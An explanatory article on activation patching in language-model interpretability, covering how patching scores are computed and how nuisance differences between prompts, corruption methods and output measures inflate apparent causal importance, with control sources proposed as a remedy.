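# Confounds in activation patching: how nuisance information inflates apparent causal importance

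## What activation patching measures and what is inferred from it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the value that part took on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers have used it to locate where language models retrieve facts, to study how gender bias reaches the output, and to isolate circuits, the small sub-networks responsible for particular tasks. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls patching and its derivatives the field's "de facto standard instruments" for causal attribution.

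The effect of a patch is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because the overwritten state holds far more than the one piece of information the researcher is studying. Patching a part of the model can change the output even if that part doesn't have the role a researcher would infer from the experiment.

### The parts that researchers patch

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to the stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to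 the stream at its own position. The layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in patching experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

A researcher can patch the output of one head, the output of one MLP layer, or the whole residual stream at one layer and position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer parts. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so overwriting one head's output leaves in place everything else that earlier layers wrote. Later layers then compute from a mixture of activations from two inputs.

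### Three runs and a score

Activation patching takes three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the source run, the network processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its internal states. The output favours "Paris".
2. In the base run, the network processes the Colosseum prompt without interference. The output favours "Rome".
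3. In the patched run, the network processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the state of one component with the saved state from the source run. Everything after that point computes as usual.

The base is also commonly called the "destination" or "target". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define activation patching under the name "interchange intervention" and propose treating the two terms as synonyms.

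The usual output measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose the runs give these made-up values:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 16.0 | 12.0 | +4.0 |
| Base | 11.0 | 15.0 | −4.0 |
| Patched | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |

The total effect is what replacing the whole input does to the measure: 4 − (−4) = 8. The patching effect is what replacing the one component does: −2 − (−4) = 2. Dividing the second by the first gives the normalised recovery score:

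recovery = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base) = 2 / 8 = 0.25

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the measure, and 1 means it moved the measure all the way to its source value. Scores usually fall between the two, but a component gets a negative score if patching it moves the measure away from the source value. In the example, the model would still say "Rome", so counting changed answers would have shown no effect.

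Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities partly because it is unaffected by anything that raises both cities' logits equally, and partly because changes in probability depend so heavily on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty. But the logit difference can also shift towards "Paris" without any rise in the "Paris" logit. If the patched logits had been 11 for "Paris" and 13 for "Rome", the recovery would again be 0.25, with the "Paris" logit unchanged from the base run. A patch that merely damages the network can produce this pattern, because the base run favours "Rome" and general damage weakens that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

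The score also depends on how the base run is made. Some experiments add random noise to the encoding of the landmark's name instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peaks. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping tokens.

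### Noising, denoising and ablation

Many papers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Denoising copies clean states into a corrupted run to find patches that restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted states into a clean run to find patches that break it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

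Noising and denoising can identify different components of the same circuit. Suppose a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one neuron that responds to the combination of the two words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's encoding breaks the completion, so noising identifies all of them. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves the encoding of "Peace" corrupted, and the neuron needs both words. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that in general the two methods estimate different causal quantities, which differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

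Ablation needs no source prompt. The researcher overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value and observes how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is somewhat arbitrary because later layers may rely on the component's average output. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies across that set. Geiger and colleagues note that such tests address whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

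### The IOI task and its circuit

The standard test case for all of these methods is indirect object identification (IOI). For example, given "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small and proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that does roughly this. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has already occurred and where. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Backup Name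 Mover Heads normally do little of this, but take over when the regular ones are disabled. Two of the other three groups produce the duplicate signal in a second way, and the third, the Negative Name Movers, pushes the output away from the correct answer.

GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the task. The circuit on its own achieves 87% of that, but disabling all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit largely with path patching, which restricts the patch to chosen connections between components. Plain patching misses parts of the circuit; when Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time with swapped names, only one of the three Name Movers stood out on the logit difference.

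The circuit matters beyond this one sentence pattern. Researchers have since used it as a reference for grading automated circuit discovery, and the task is now part of an interpretability benchmark (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*).

### Four claims behind one result

Suppose that patching an MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name gives a recovery of 0.8. It is tempting to write that this layer "stores where the landmark is". At least four claims are mixed together in that sentence:

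1. The patch changed the output.
2. The component carries the task variable, here the landmark's city.
3. The network uses the component for the task when nobody is patching it.
4. The component computes the task variable.

The experiment directly shows that the patch changed the output, on these prompts and by this measure. Even this effect may not hold under other conditions. Kadu and colleagues point out that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether a head that moves a logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an upstream head had changed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the same limit using the example of a model refusing a request. If an intervention at a layer induces refusal, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that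 they have found the refusal mechanism.

Whether the component encodes the landmark's city depends on what information the copied state contained. The two prompts differ in the landmark's city, country and building type, and in their wording. A state that encoded only "France" would make "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome" without encoding the city.

Showing that a state contains the city does not show that the model uses it. It may be that no later component uses that information in an ordinary run, and a patched-in vector can act through a pathway that is normally inactive. Failed patches are ambiguous as well. The head in the "Nobel Peace" example carries exactly the relevant information, yet restoring it alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of interpretability methods for non-experts, therefore goes too far in teaching that an unchanged output means the relevant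 information was somewhere else. The textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more carefully states that a successful patch does not prove a unique cause and that a failed one does not prove irrelevance.

Patching a location can change the output even if that location does not compute the variable being studied. The clearest example is at the end of the network. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer gives a recovery of exactly 1 for any pair of prompts, because the logits depend on nothing else, but that location only holds the finished result. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree throughout the network, because a state copied from a late layer already reflects everything the source run computed before it. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it directly,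 so Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier heads must supply that information. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats activation patching as evidence of where information takes effect during a run, including points that only route or collect it, and examines the network's parameters for evidence of where a capability originates.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four questions about a component that are "often collapsed": whether the behaviour depends on it, whether task information is readable from it, whether restoring its own state repairs an ablation, and whether its state can change the requested computation in another prompt. The last question is the closest to the patching experiments described here, and Quirke treats it as the hardest test to pass.

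### Why "confound" is the right word

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. The standard way to remove confounding is to intervene on the supposed cause. Activation patching is an unusually precise intervention because the researcher sets the internal state exactly, so under this strict definition its results are not confounded.

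Activation patching can still be confounded by what it copies. A copied state bundles the task variable with nuisance variables, meaning anything else that differs between base and source and can change the output, and the experiment measures the effect of the whole bundle. Similarly, a randomised trial of a tablet containing two drugs can establish that the tablet works, but adding patients will not reveal which drug is responsible. The copied state contains the cause of the change, but the experiment does not identify it because several explanations fit the data equally well. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no method can separate using only text in which they always change together. The remedy is to find inputs where one variable changes without the other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching as tracing the difference between two prompts. For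 example, copying from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into the English Colosseum prompt would locate the handling of language, whereas copying from "The Louvre is in" would locate the handling of landmarks.

### The assumptions that papers leave unstated

If a patching result supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, a paper could be expected to list them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers rarely do. They name three assumptions behind activation patching:

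- Circuit completeness: the patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the output measure reflects the causal property of interest.

Observing a large patching effect does not test completeness or exclusivity, because the effect would also appear if the patch had acted through a dormant route. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not state them explicitly. Half relied on a validation figure, such as how much of the model's performance a circuit reproduces, as if it settled the causal question.

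In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers made that substitution, depending on how strictly one resolves the coders' disagreements. This is limited evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions could hardly appear, and they agreed poorly on what counted as partial disclosure. Neither audit used a random sample. Papers on activation patching did best, with two of seven making the substitution under the strict rule. Lin and Liu credit this to that area's own literature on misleading results. Borrowing from econometrics, they propose that papers say whether the claim is causal, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they failed.

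Their list does not include an assumption about what the copied state contains. Even if the circuit were complete, every dormant pathway stayed inactive, and the logit difference were the right measure, the Eiffel Tower patch might still have worked because the state encoded "France".

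## How differences between two prompts travel together in a patch

When a copied state encodes both a landmark's city and its country, the patching effect is roughly the sum of their contributions. Depending on how the researcher picked the prompts, most of that sum can come from the variable the researcher was not studying.

### Splitting the effect in two

Take one component. Let h be its state in the base run and h + d its state in the source run, so d is the change that the patch makes. Write M(h) for the output measure as a function of this state, with the rest of the base run held fixed. The patching effect is M(h + d) − M(h), and for small changes it is close to

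effect ≈ g · d

Here g is the gradient of M, a list with one number per entry of the state that gives how fast M rises as that entry rises. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Now suppose that part of the change comes from the task variable and the rest from nuisance variables, so d = d_task + d_nuisance. Then

effect ≈ g · d_task + g · d_nuisance

Suppose the state has just two entries, one for the city and one for the country. The gradient of the logit difference is (2, 2), the city part of the change is (0.1, 0), and the country part is (0, 0.5). The city contributes 0.2 and the country contributes 1.0, so the patch moves the logit difference by 1.2. Real states have no labelled entries, so a researcher sees only the total.

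The approximation is good enough that researchers use it as a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each component as g · d instead of running every patch. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes how two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all components on a prompt pair, which the researcher then averages over pairs. The shortcut sometimes fails. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading error is ½ dᵀHd, where H describes how the gradient changes as the state moves. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the errors on GPT-2.

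Substituting the split into the curvature term produces a cross-term, d_taskᵀ H d_nuisance, which can't be assigned to either part alone. When it is large, there is no single answer to how much of the effect came from the city. Changing the prompts also changes such interactions. The simple sum is enough for the rest of this section.

### Why more pairs do not help

Suppose a researcher patches the component across many pairs of landmarks. The city differs in every pair and contributes a = 0.2. The country differs in a fraction q of the pairs and contributes b = 1.0 whenever it does. Then

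mean effect = a + qb

If every pair crosses a border, as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum do, q is 1 and the mean effect is 1.2, six times the city's contribution. If half the pairs stay within one country, as the Colosseum and the Leaning Tower of Pisa do, the mean effect is 0.7. If no pair crosses a border, it is 0.2.

At q = 1, the values a = 0.2 and b = 1.0 fit the data as well as a = 1.2 and b = 0, or a = b = 0.6. All three predict the same effect in every pair, so no analysis of the data can distinguish them. Adding pairs only makes the estimate of a + b more precise. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of that estimate is 0.05 with 100 pairs and 0.005 with 10,000. Normalising doesn't separate a from b either, because the recovery score only divides the same mixture by the total effect.

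Variation in the nuisance variable helps if the researcher records it. When q = 0.5, a researcher who knows which pairs cross a border can average the two groups separately, get 1.2 and 0.2, and subtract. A researcher who didn't think to record the country sees only the overall average, 0.7.

A nuisance variable inflates the result only when it tends to favour the source answer. A difference in wording that favours the source answer in half the pairs and the base answer in the other half adds scatter but averages out to about zero. One that consistently favours the base answer hides a real effect. For example, b = −0.2 at q = 1 would cancel the city's contribution completely.

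### The usual nuisance variables

Suppose the task variable is the operation a prompt requests, with synonym prompts as the base and antonym prompts as the source. The two prompts in each pair differ in the operation and in something else.

| Nuisance variable | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token | Synonym of "hot": | Antonym of "hot": |
| Topic | Synonym of "happy": | Antonym of "rich": |
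| Wording | Give a synonym of "hot": | What is the opposite of "hot"? |
| Format | Synonym of "hot": | Antonym of "hot": (a) flat (b) cold |
| Position and length | Synonym of "hot": | Antonym of the word "hot" in English: |

The answer token is probably the most troublesome difference, because it favours the source answer by definition. Patching in a late component that holds only the word "cold", and not the idea of opposites, shifts the logit difference between "cold" and "warm" exactly as a component carrying "antonym" would. In multiple-choice questions, the answer has both a letter and the content it stands for, and a patch can carry either. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore uses two sets of corrupted prompts, one that swaps the correct symbol and one that swaps the correct content.

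The signal that reaches the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit could contain which name was repeated or where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested the two separately by patching the heads that detect the repetition. Patching from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that reduction. A researcher who changed the name and its position together could have concluded that these heads transmit the name, when nearly all of the effect came from its position.

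Length matters because researchers usually match states by position. If one prompt begins "The war lasted" and another "The Black Plague lasted", every later word has shifted, and a patch at the same position number copies the state of a different word. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, instead match spans by their role in the sentence, so "war" is matched with "Black Plague". They also show that when researchers add up a connection's scores over all positions, positive and negative scores can cancel, and many small scores can outrank one large one. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, allowing cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 4% from changing only the data sample.

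As a precaution, researchers commonly discard pairs of unequal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which substitutes made-up material into drug names, kept only sets whose four versions had the same number of tokens, both in the name and in the whole prompt. After a further filter for measurable signal, 168 sets remained.

### The corrupted prompt decides what patching traces

The measured effect includes only the variables that differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the consequences for an IOI sentence with the names "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary".

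| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The value of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Specifics of the task, such as whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

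These choices change which heads a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda used the same model and method in two experiments. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching identified three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second "John" alone, patching with the logit difference metric identified all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no S-Inhibition Heads.

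Patching between two prompts does not reveal components that handle only what the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss a component that makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts need a country as the answer. For exploration, they suggest small, specific changes between prompts, to narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they suggest a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

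### Noise, token swaps and output measures

In 2023, researchers had little agreement on how to corrupt a prompt, and adding random noise to the key tokens was one of the two prominent methods. Zhang and Nanda used the IOI task to investigate why noise had given higher peaks than token swaps on factual prompts. On clean sentences, the Name Mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the second name preserved this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. Noise disrupted the pattern, leaving 0.26 of the attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

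Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap (a score of 1.04), but only 0.49 after noise. A noised run lacks the answer and is also generally disrupted, so a patch into it measures some mixture of supplying information and repairing damage. In the formula, the disruption is a nuisance variable with q = 1. The sign of its effect is hard to predict, since noise made these heads look less important but raised the peak on the factual prompts.

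Researchers have since moved to token swaps and other real inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, sets components only to values they would take on a real alternative input, not to constants or noisy values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the same benchmark, with a fixed alternative for every input so that all entrants face the same comparison. By late 2026, *PatchLens* included a minimally different prompt in its explanation of patching for non-experts.

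The choice of output measure can also remove a nuisance variable's contribution, g · d_nuisance, even if the copied state contains the variable. For example, if a head raises the logits of all names equally, the logit difference between two names does not change.

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of metric can change the location of an effect as well as its size. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they compared the summed effects of MLP layers at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. With token swaps, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect was larger at the middle tokens when they measured the logit difference. The evidence that models process facts at the last token of the subject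 therefore looks much stronger when measured by probability.

Probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. After the IOI swap, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head had to score below −0.027 to be detected. One of the two Negative Name Movers scored −0.022, so probability missed it, but the logit difference detected it. The logit difference became the usual recommendation because of these results, despite its weakness for patches that merely damage the network.

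### Heads that carry a task in one format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the heads with the largest patching effects represent a task the same way when the prompt format changes. They used seven relations, such as antonym and cause-and-effect, and wrote each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Each prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a query. They tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

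For the patching ranking, they scrambled the examples so that the relation disappeared ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?"). They then inserted each head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For a second ranking, they compared each head's outputs across all prompts, without patching, and gave a high score to heads whose outputs were similar whenever the prompts shared a relation, whatever their format.

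In every model, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and between zero and four in their top twenty. When Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top patching heads, the resulting vectors grouped by prompt format, and vectors for the same relation in open and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

In one example, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the query "salty". They then added a vector for "antonym" to the model's state. The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of fragments of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors built from the format-stable heads raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, by 35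 to 54 points.

The heads found by patching do drive the behaviour. When Opiełka and colleagues also patched across formats, they again found some of the original patching heads, and never the stable ones. Between English and French open prompts, four of the original five reappeared. Patches into multiple-choice prompts were much weaker, with a largest effect of 0.02 or less, compared with 0.41 from French into English. "Antonym in this format" therefore describes the content of the patching heads better than "antonym". The stable heads carry the relation more cleanly, but patching them does not restore the task.

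In the main experiment, the intact and scrambled prompts had the same format, so q was 0 for format and format added nothing to the scores. But because format never varied, the experiment couldn't show whether the heads depended on it, which is a separate problem from inflation.

### When the scored tokens imitate a depth pattern

Nuisance variables can also enter through the tokens on which a researcher scores the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with ablation in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, but any patching sweep that averages over different kinds of answer can have the same problem.

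One experiment disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by blending each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average. It measured how much this reduced accuracy at predicting the token three places beyond the visible text, on maths solutions (GSM8K) and encyclopedia articles (Wikitext). The final measure was how much more the early disturbance reduced accuracy on maths than on encyclopedia text, minus the same difference for the late disturbance. A positive value looks like evidence that early layers specialise in maths.

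| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| Whitespace excluded | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Whitespace share, maths / encyclopedia | 8.1% / 2.5% | 9.5% / 2.8% | 8.2% / 2.7% |

The value for all tokens was positive in all five models that Li and colleagues checked, but only because of blank spaces, which are much more common as targets in the maths solutions. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91% of maths positions, whatever the right token was, so accuracy on actual spaces rose from about 2% to between 79 and 95%. This made the late disturbance look mild on maths and the early one harmful by comparison.

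Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on other pairs of datasets. Their screening rule rated some pairs, including the original one, at high or medium risk. Those pairs produced 14 positive results, and all 14 turned negative without whitespace. A gentler correction, which gave both datasets the encyclopedia's mix of tokens, reversed the original result in two of the three models in the table and left Gemma slightly positive. The whitespace finding is specific to this kind of disturbance and to predictions three tokens ahead. Agreement across five models would normally count as good evidence, but these models agreed because they were all given the same mix of tokens.

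### What minimally different prompts remove and what they leave

Using prompts that differ in only one thing removes many confounds. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a fact or a rule in a reasoning problem while preserving the prompt's format and length, "so that any change in the output can be attributed to the perturbed information". Format, length, position and the surrounding words are the same in both prompts, so q is 0 for each of them and they can't inflate the average.

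But a small change in the text can change the content a lot, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The difference in the answer token is even harder to remove, because researchers pick pairs in which the correct answer changes so that the logit difference has two answers to compare. This fixes q at 1 for the answer. Separating the answer from the task requires a control source that keeps one and changes the other.

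Matching prompts also makes some patches nearly trivial. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) compares prompts containing a conflict between words with neutral prompts that have the same target, distractor and token length. The two prompts differ at exactly two token positions. Patching both positions in an early layer nearly replaces the input difference, as the paper points out, so high recovery there is unsurprising and provides little evidence about the mechanism.

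Minimal pairs hold the wording fixed, so their results may apply only to that wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used pairs such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used a gradient-based method related to patching to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two further tasks and in a second model, and Wu and colleagues doubt that any single circuit covers every phrasing of a task.

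A component that matters for every example of a task may still not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used minimally altered prompts and two fast approximations to patching to find circuits for six tasks in five models. Disabling a task's circuit generally hurt performance more than disabling a random set of components of the same size. But with one approximation, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, and with the other the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their components, largely MLP layers.

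Some of this comes from the test, because setting a whole MLP layer's output to zero removes everything the layer does, not just what differed between the two prompts. But Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks but unstable. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

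## Control sources that test what a patch carries

A researcher can separate the task variable from a nuisance variable, such as the answer token, by repeating the patch with a control source. The control source keeps the suspected nuisance variable but does not change the task variable.

### The specific effect

The quantity of interest is then a difference between two patching effects:

specific effect = effect of the task-changing source − effect of the control source

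Split the patch into a task part and a nuisance part as before, and write d_control for the change that the control source makes to the state. The specific effect is approximately

g · d_task + g · d_nuisance − g · d_control

If the control makes the same nuisance change as the task-changing source, the last two terms cancel and only the task variable's contribution remains. For example, if copying a state from an antonym prompt into a synonym prompt moves the logit difference by 1.2, and a control source with the same answer word but no request for an antonym moves it by 1.0, then the specific effect is 0.2 and the answer word accounts for the other 1.0.

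The subtraction is only as accurate as the match between the control's nuisance change and the patch's. If the control's nuisance change had an effect of 0.5 instead of 1.0, the subtraction would give 0.7 and overstate the operation's share. If it had an effect of 1.5, the result would be −0.3. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, accepts that no control matches everything and recommends matching the nuisance variables as closely as the construction allows, removing the variable under test, and then measuring and reporting whatever still differs. Eftekharizadeh also required in advance that the control reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

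### Eight controls and the explanations they test

Take "Synonym of "hot":" as the base prompt and "Antonym of "hot":" as the task-changing source.

| Control | What the researcher patches in | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | State from "Which word means the same as "hot"?" | Any change of context has this effect |
| Same answer | State from "Synonym of "chilly":", also answered by "cold" | The patch carries the answer, not the operation |
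| Same prompt | The base run's own state | The patching procedure disturbs the run |
| Shuffled tokens | State from "Antonym of "rich":" | The patch carries particular words |
| Random vector of equal norm | Random numbers, scaled to the same length | Any push of this size has this effect |
| Zero vector | Zeros | Removing the base state is enough |
| Another layer's state | State from the source prompt, taken from a different layer | The layer does not matter |
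| Random other heads | Source states of heads outside the proposed set | Any heads would do |

The shuffled-token control changes the words but keeps the operation, so patching a component that carries the operation should still produce most of the original effect. With the other controls, most of the effect should disappear. The same-prompt control overwrites a state with itself, so its effect should be zero, and anything above rounding error suggests a bug.

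A patch that does no better than a random vector is suspect, but doing better is only a mild test. In a space of n dimensions, the dot product of the gradient with a random vector is typically about 1/√n of what it would be if the two pointed the same way. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions, so the typical figure is about 2%. For small patches, almost any vector with some structure will do better than that. A large random vector can also disrupt later layers, which the gradient does not capture.

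Two patches of the same length can still disturb the model by different amounts. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares patches built from different encodings of the same activations. One of its controls rescales a patch until it changes the model's output distribution, excluding the two candidate answers, as much as a reference patch does. On average, this brought the patches' effects on the answer closer to the reference for subject–verb agreement, but moved them further away for grammatical gender, even though the matching had succeeded.

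Random heads should come from the same layers as the heads under test, because a head's layer affects how strongly it can change the output. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) uses three layer-matched random sets as its baseline. Even with matching, the comparison can depend on how the effect is scored. Eftekharizadeh found that 24 of 476 components in Qwen3 1.7B recovered 91% of a hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. When the score covered the whole output sequence instead of one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

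### A repair that did not transfer

Quirke used several of these controls to test attention heads in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, all instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used 25 prompts for each of five kinds of calculation: arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

Quirke first set each head's output to zero and looked for heads whose loss hurt one kind of calculation more than the others. The five most selective heads formed the set for that model and calculation. Simple classifiers identified the kind of calculation in a prompt from these heads' outputs with 76 to 93% accuracy. Quirke then patched the heads between prompts with the same template and candidate answers but opposite operations. The full transfer test, with matched controls, covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation.

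Clock times in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Disabling the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. The leading head seemed to matter while the model was processing the prompt. Restoring the head's original output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the ablation damage, compared with 6% at the answer's positions.

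Quirke then copied states from time-addition prompts into time-subtraction prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the source's answer.

| Heads patched | Addition source | Same-computation source | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading head | +1.209 | +1.338 | −0.129 |
| All five heads | +1.328 | +1.600 | −0.272 |

An increase of 1.209 nats more than triples the answer's probability. But a control source that requested the same operation as the base, in a different surface form, produced a larger increase, so the result is not good evidence that the head carries "add". The addition patch also raised other answers related to the operation, along with distractors that were impossible or only had the right format. Quirke concluded that the head had moved broad prompt context. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the head is in the model's first layer and can read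 only the encodings of individual tokens and their positions.

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring the original state at the prompt's positions repaired most of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. Patching one head in Llama's digit task and one in Mistral's date task raised the source answer by only 0.001 nats each, and patching a head in Llama's comparison task lowered it by 0.21. In Mistral's comparison task, patching the leading head moved the source answer 0.236 nats closer to overtaking the correct one, but a source requesting the same relation moved it further, by 0.279.

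Most of these head patches have no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. Quirke's argument depends only on the addition source not doing clearly better than the control.

### What the positive controls leave open

A failed transfer means little unless the same method can succeed when there is something to transfer. Quirke ran two positive controls to check that it can.

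In one test, Quirke added a function vector, a direction averaged from prompts that demonstrate a task, to Qwen's residual stream. On comparison prompts that left the operation unspecified, the vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt specified the opposite operation, the rate stayed at 0.00. The failed head patches had to overcome this same kind of competing instruction.

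The other positive control used a tiny two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract while keeping only the last digit. Quirke trained it three times from different random starting points. All three versions learned the task, but only one stored the operation compactly in the residual stream at the position of the cue that named it. In that version, adding the direction for the other operation raised the switching rate from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random vector of equal norm reached 0.33. The other two versions had no strong compact state to move, so they provided no test of the method.

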